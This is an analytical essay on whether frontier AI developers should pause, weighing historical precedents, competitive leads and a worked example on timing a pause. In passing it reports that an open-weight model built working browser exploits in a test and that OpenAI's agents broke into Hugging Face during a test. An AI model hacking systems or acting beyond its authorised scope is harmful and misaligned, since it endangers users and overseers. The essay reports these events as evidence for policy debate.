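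But AI companies have much more money at stake than the biologists did, and their Chinese competitors answer to a different government. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, so investors would also resist a halt.

Having few participants doesn't guarantee that all of them will hold back, either. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions. Ord recounts that Joliot-Curie's team decided to publish anyway. That one refusal ended the attempt. A week after the team's second article, German officials met in secret to discuss fission, and a weapons project followed. Silence might not have delayed others for long, because Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

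A halt also can't recall copies of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, just as a ban on CFCs could not remove the gas already in the air. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an Epoch test, one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Customers who can switch

Most makers of spray cans could replace CFCs with a cheaper propellant, but an AI developer has no safer, equally capable model to sell in place of its best one. It can keep selling its existing models during a pause, and it can study smaller ones, as OpenAI did in 2026. This makes a short pause easier to sustain.

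Customers can substitute a competitor's model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that the Chinese model ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one index, at half the price. People who gave up CFC deodorants stopped adding to the damage, but customers who leave a paused developer for a less careful one move their money to the company that is taking more risk.

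### How large the leads are

A developer's *lead* is how many months ahead of its nearest rival it is. If it pauses while the rival keeps its pace, it loses a month of lead for every month it stops. It may also need its lead for more than one pause, because safeguards against one danger, such as hacking, may do little about a later model that can automate AI research.

Leading AI developers had only short leads at the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 174 points on Epoch's index of general capability, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026). Google was not far behind in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini model was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

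The gap to open-weight models was larger, but estimates varied:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
- Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.
- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla for Chinese models.

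The estimates differ partly because a lead depends on the skill being measured. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of benchmarks can fairly compare models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

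These comparisons also cover mostly public models, and the companies have stronger ones they have not released. A developer knows how good its own unreleased models are but has to guess about its rivals'. The Americans also had to guess how far Germany's atomic bomb programme had got during the Second World War.

A rival's past pace may also be a poor guide to its future pace. Ord writes that the American bomb programme was behind the British one on theory until about 1941. Once the US government committed to the programme, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as in the previous three.

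### When to spend a lead

Suppose a developer has a nine-month lead over a rival that keeps working at the same pace. The developer sees a danger now that a three-month pause would remove, and it expects a larger danger later that will take eight months to remove. Dealing with both would take eleven months.

In an example with invented figures, the present danger has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the later one has an 8% chance. If each month of pausing removes an equal share of the danger, and the developer stops pausing when its lead runs out, a month of pausing now removes a third of a percentage point of risk, while a month of pausing later removes a full point.

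On these estimates, the developer's best choice is to pause for one month now. It can then still take the full eight months for the later job, and only about 0.7 points of danger remain. If it pauses for three months now, it has only six left for the eight-month job, and two points remain. If it doesn't pause now, one point remains and a month of its lead goes unused. The table shows what happens when the estimates change.

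| Estimates | No pause now | One month now | Three months now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 1.0 | **0.7** | 2.0 |
| The later danger takes five months to remove | 1.0 | 0.7 | **0** |
| The present danger is 6% | 6.0 | 4.0 | **2.0** |
| The lead is equally likely to be 6 or 12 months | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| There is a 75% chance that the lead vanishes before the later danger | 7.0 | 6.7 | **6.5** |
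| The rival joins the pause now | 1.0 | 0.7 | **0** |

*Danger remaining, in percentage points. Bold marks the best choice in each row.*

The full three-month pause is best if the present danger exceeds 3%, because above that level a month used now removes more danger than a month used later. It is also best if a month saved for later has less than a one in three chance of being useful. A developer that expects a rival to catch up anyway, or to steal its model, should therefore use its lead early.

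In this example, uncertainty about the size of the lead has the opposite effect, and the developer does best to save all of it for later. If the lead is twelve months, a one-month pause now takes nothing away from later pauses, but if it is six, the same pause uses up a month that would have removed three times as much danger later.

The example assumes that none of the safety work can be reused. If the three-month pause produced methods that cut the later job from eight months to six, both would fit within nine months and no danger would remain. This is a good reason to pause early for work that will also help with later models, such as better monitoring. But if the later job achieves nothing unless the developer finishes it, pausing for three months now leaves the whole 8% risk in place.

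Nobody seems to have a nine-month lead now. With a three-month lead, about the size of Raschka's estimate for Kimi, the developer should save all of it for the later danger, and six points would remain. If the rival agreed to stop for as long as the developer did, the developer could remove both dangers completely. When leads are this short, persuading rivals to join a pause matters much more than choosing the best month to start it.

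### Pausing early or keeping the lead

People who favour an early pause can cite CFCs and Fukushima, where waiting was a serious mistake. Many of them also think there is little time left. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. He added that the AI companies could choose to stop.

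Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who says Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. If she is right, Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when it has a clear lead, and public scores show no such lead over OpenAI.

An early pause is useful only if the developer knows what to do with the time. The biologists in 1974 had a meeting to prepare for and experiments they could run. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend. Without a plan, a three-month pause might achieve little. But a company without a plan will probably also need more time later than it expects, so it has reason to start the research early even if it does not pause.

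Opponents of one developer pausing alone often accept that the danger is real. On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, but it fears that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. The short gaps between developers support this argument, at least against pauses of many months.

The argument depends on rivals keeping their pace without the leader. Anthropic's redactions suggest it believes its rivals could speed up by learning from its work. If they can, a leader that stopped releasing models and research might slow them down too, and so lose less than a month of its lead for each month it paused. Also, being overtaken is dangerous only if the new leader is less careful.

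### Slow adoption as a source of time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years. They accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object to making the status quo a goal in itself.

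They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put less weight on restraining developers and more on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. The Firefox test supports this emphasis on resilience. GLM 5.3 worked out its attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so faster updates would have protected people whatever the leading developers did.

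Slow adoption protects much less against harms that do not depend on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the main model involved. Criminals can also start using a new model before hospitals or law firms adopt it. The argument is therefore more reassuring about jobs and institutions than about hacking or loss of control.

### Whether the comparisons mislead

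A more basic objection is that AI differs so much from earlier technologies that historical comparisons only mislead. People do choose comparisons that suit their conclusions. Axios reported that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, instead puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. The nuclear comparison suggests a sudden disaster and the other suggests decades of adjustment, but neither is evidence about which will happen.

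Ord takes a middle position, treating the history of the bomb as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can reveal hazards but can't serve as a map. He warned in 2022 that the differences were large, because the world was not on the brink of total war and companies, rather than national programmes, might develop the new technologies. The first difference looks smaller now that the American Treasury Secretary has said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

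The objection is strong against anyone who uses the cases to estimate how dangerous AI is. The fate of the ozone layer is not evidence about whether a model will escape human control. The objection is weaker against lessons about how organisations behave, because AI companies also have managers who lose money by stopping and staff whose warnings don't reach them. Nobody can avoid relying on the past altogether. Extending METR's trend into next year, for example, assumes that AI will keep improving as it has so far, which may also prove wrong.

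### The factual questions behind the dispute

Much of the disagreement stems from facts that nobody yet knows, including how soon AI will automate AI research and whether progress will then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings made him much more confident that automation is near, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

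Davidson describes a loop in which better models do more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop could stall at the second step if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. He thinks that the doubling of speed so far rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

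Kapoor and colleagues doubt that full automation is so close. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended work, and in their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. This does not contradict METR's findings, since much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. More trials on open-ended research would help settle the question.

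When a leader should pause also depends on whether AI speeds up its rival's research as much as its own. If AI doubles the leader's research speed while the rival stays at the old pace, the leader does a year's worth of old-pace research in six months and extends its lead by about six months. Waiting would then make a later pause easier. If AI speeds up the rival's research just as much, the leader gains nothing by waiting.

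It is also unclear how rivals would respond to a long pause, because OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short and partial. Governments could learn more by asking other developers, including Chinese ones, what they would accept in return for stopping and how they would let others check that they had stopped.

The worked example depends most on how much danger a month of safety work removes, and there is very little evidence about that. OpenAI's test results for Astra do not isolate the effect of its pause. A developer could learn more from its next pause by writing down beforehand which risks it expects to reduce, then running the same tests before and after.
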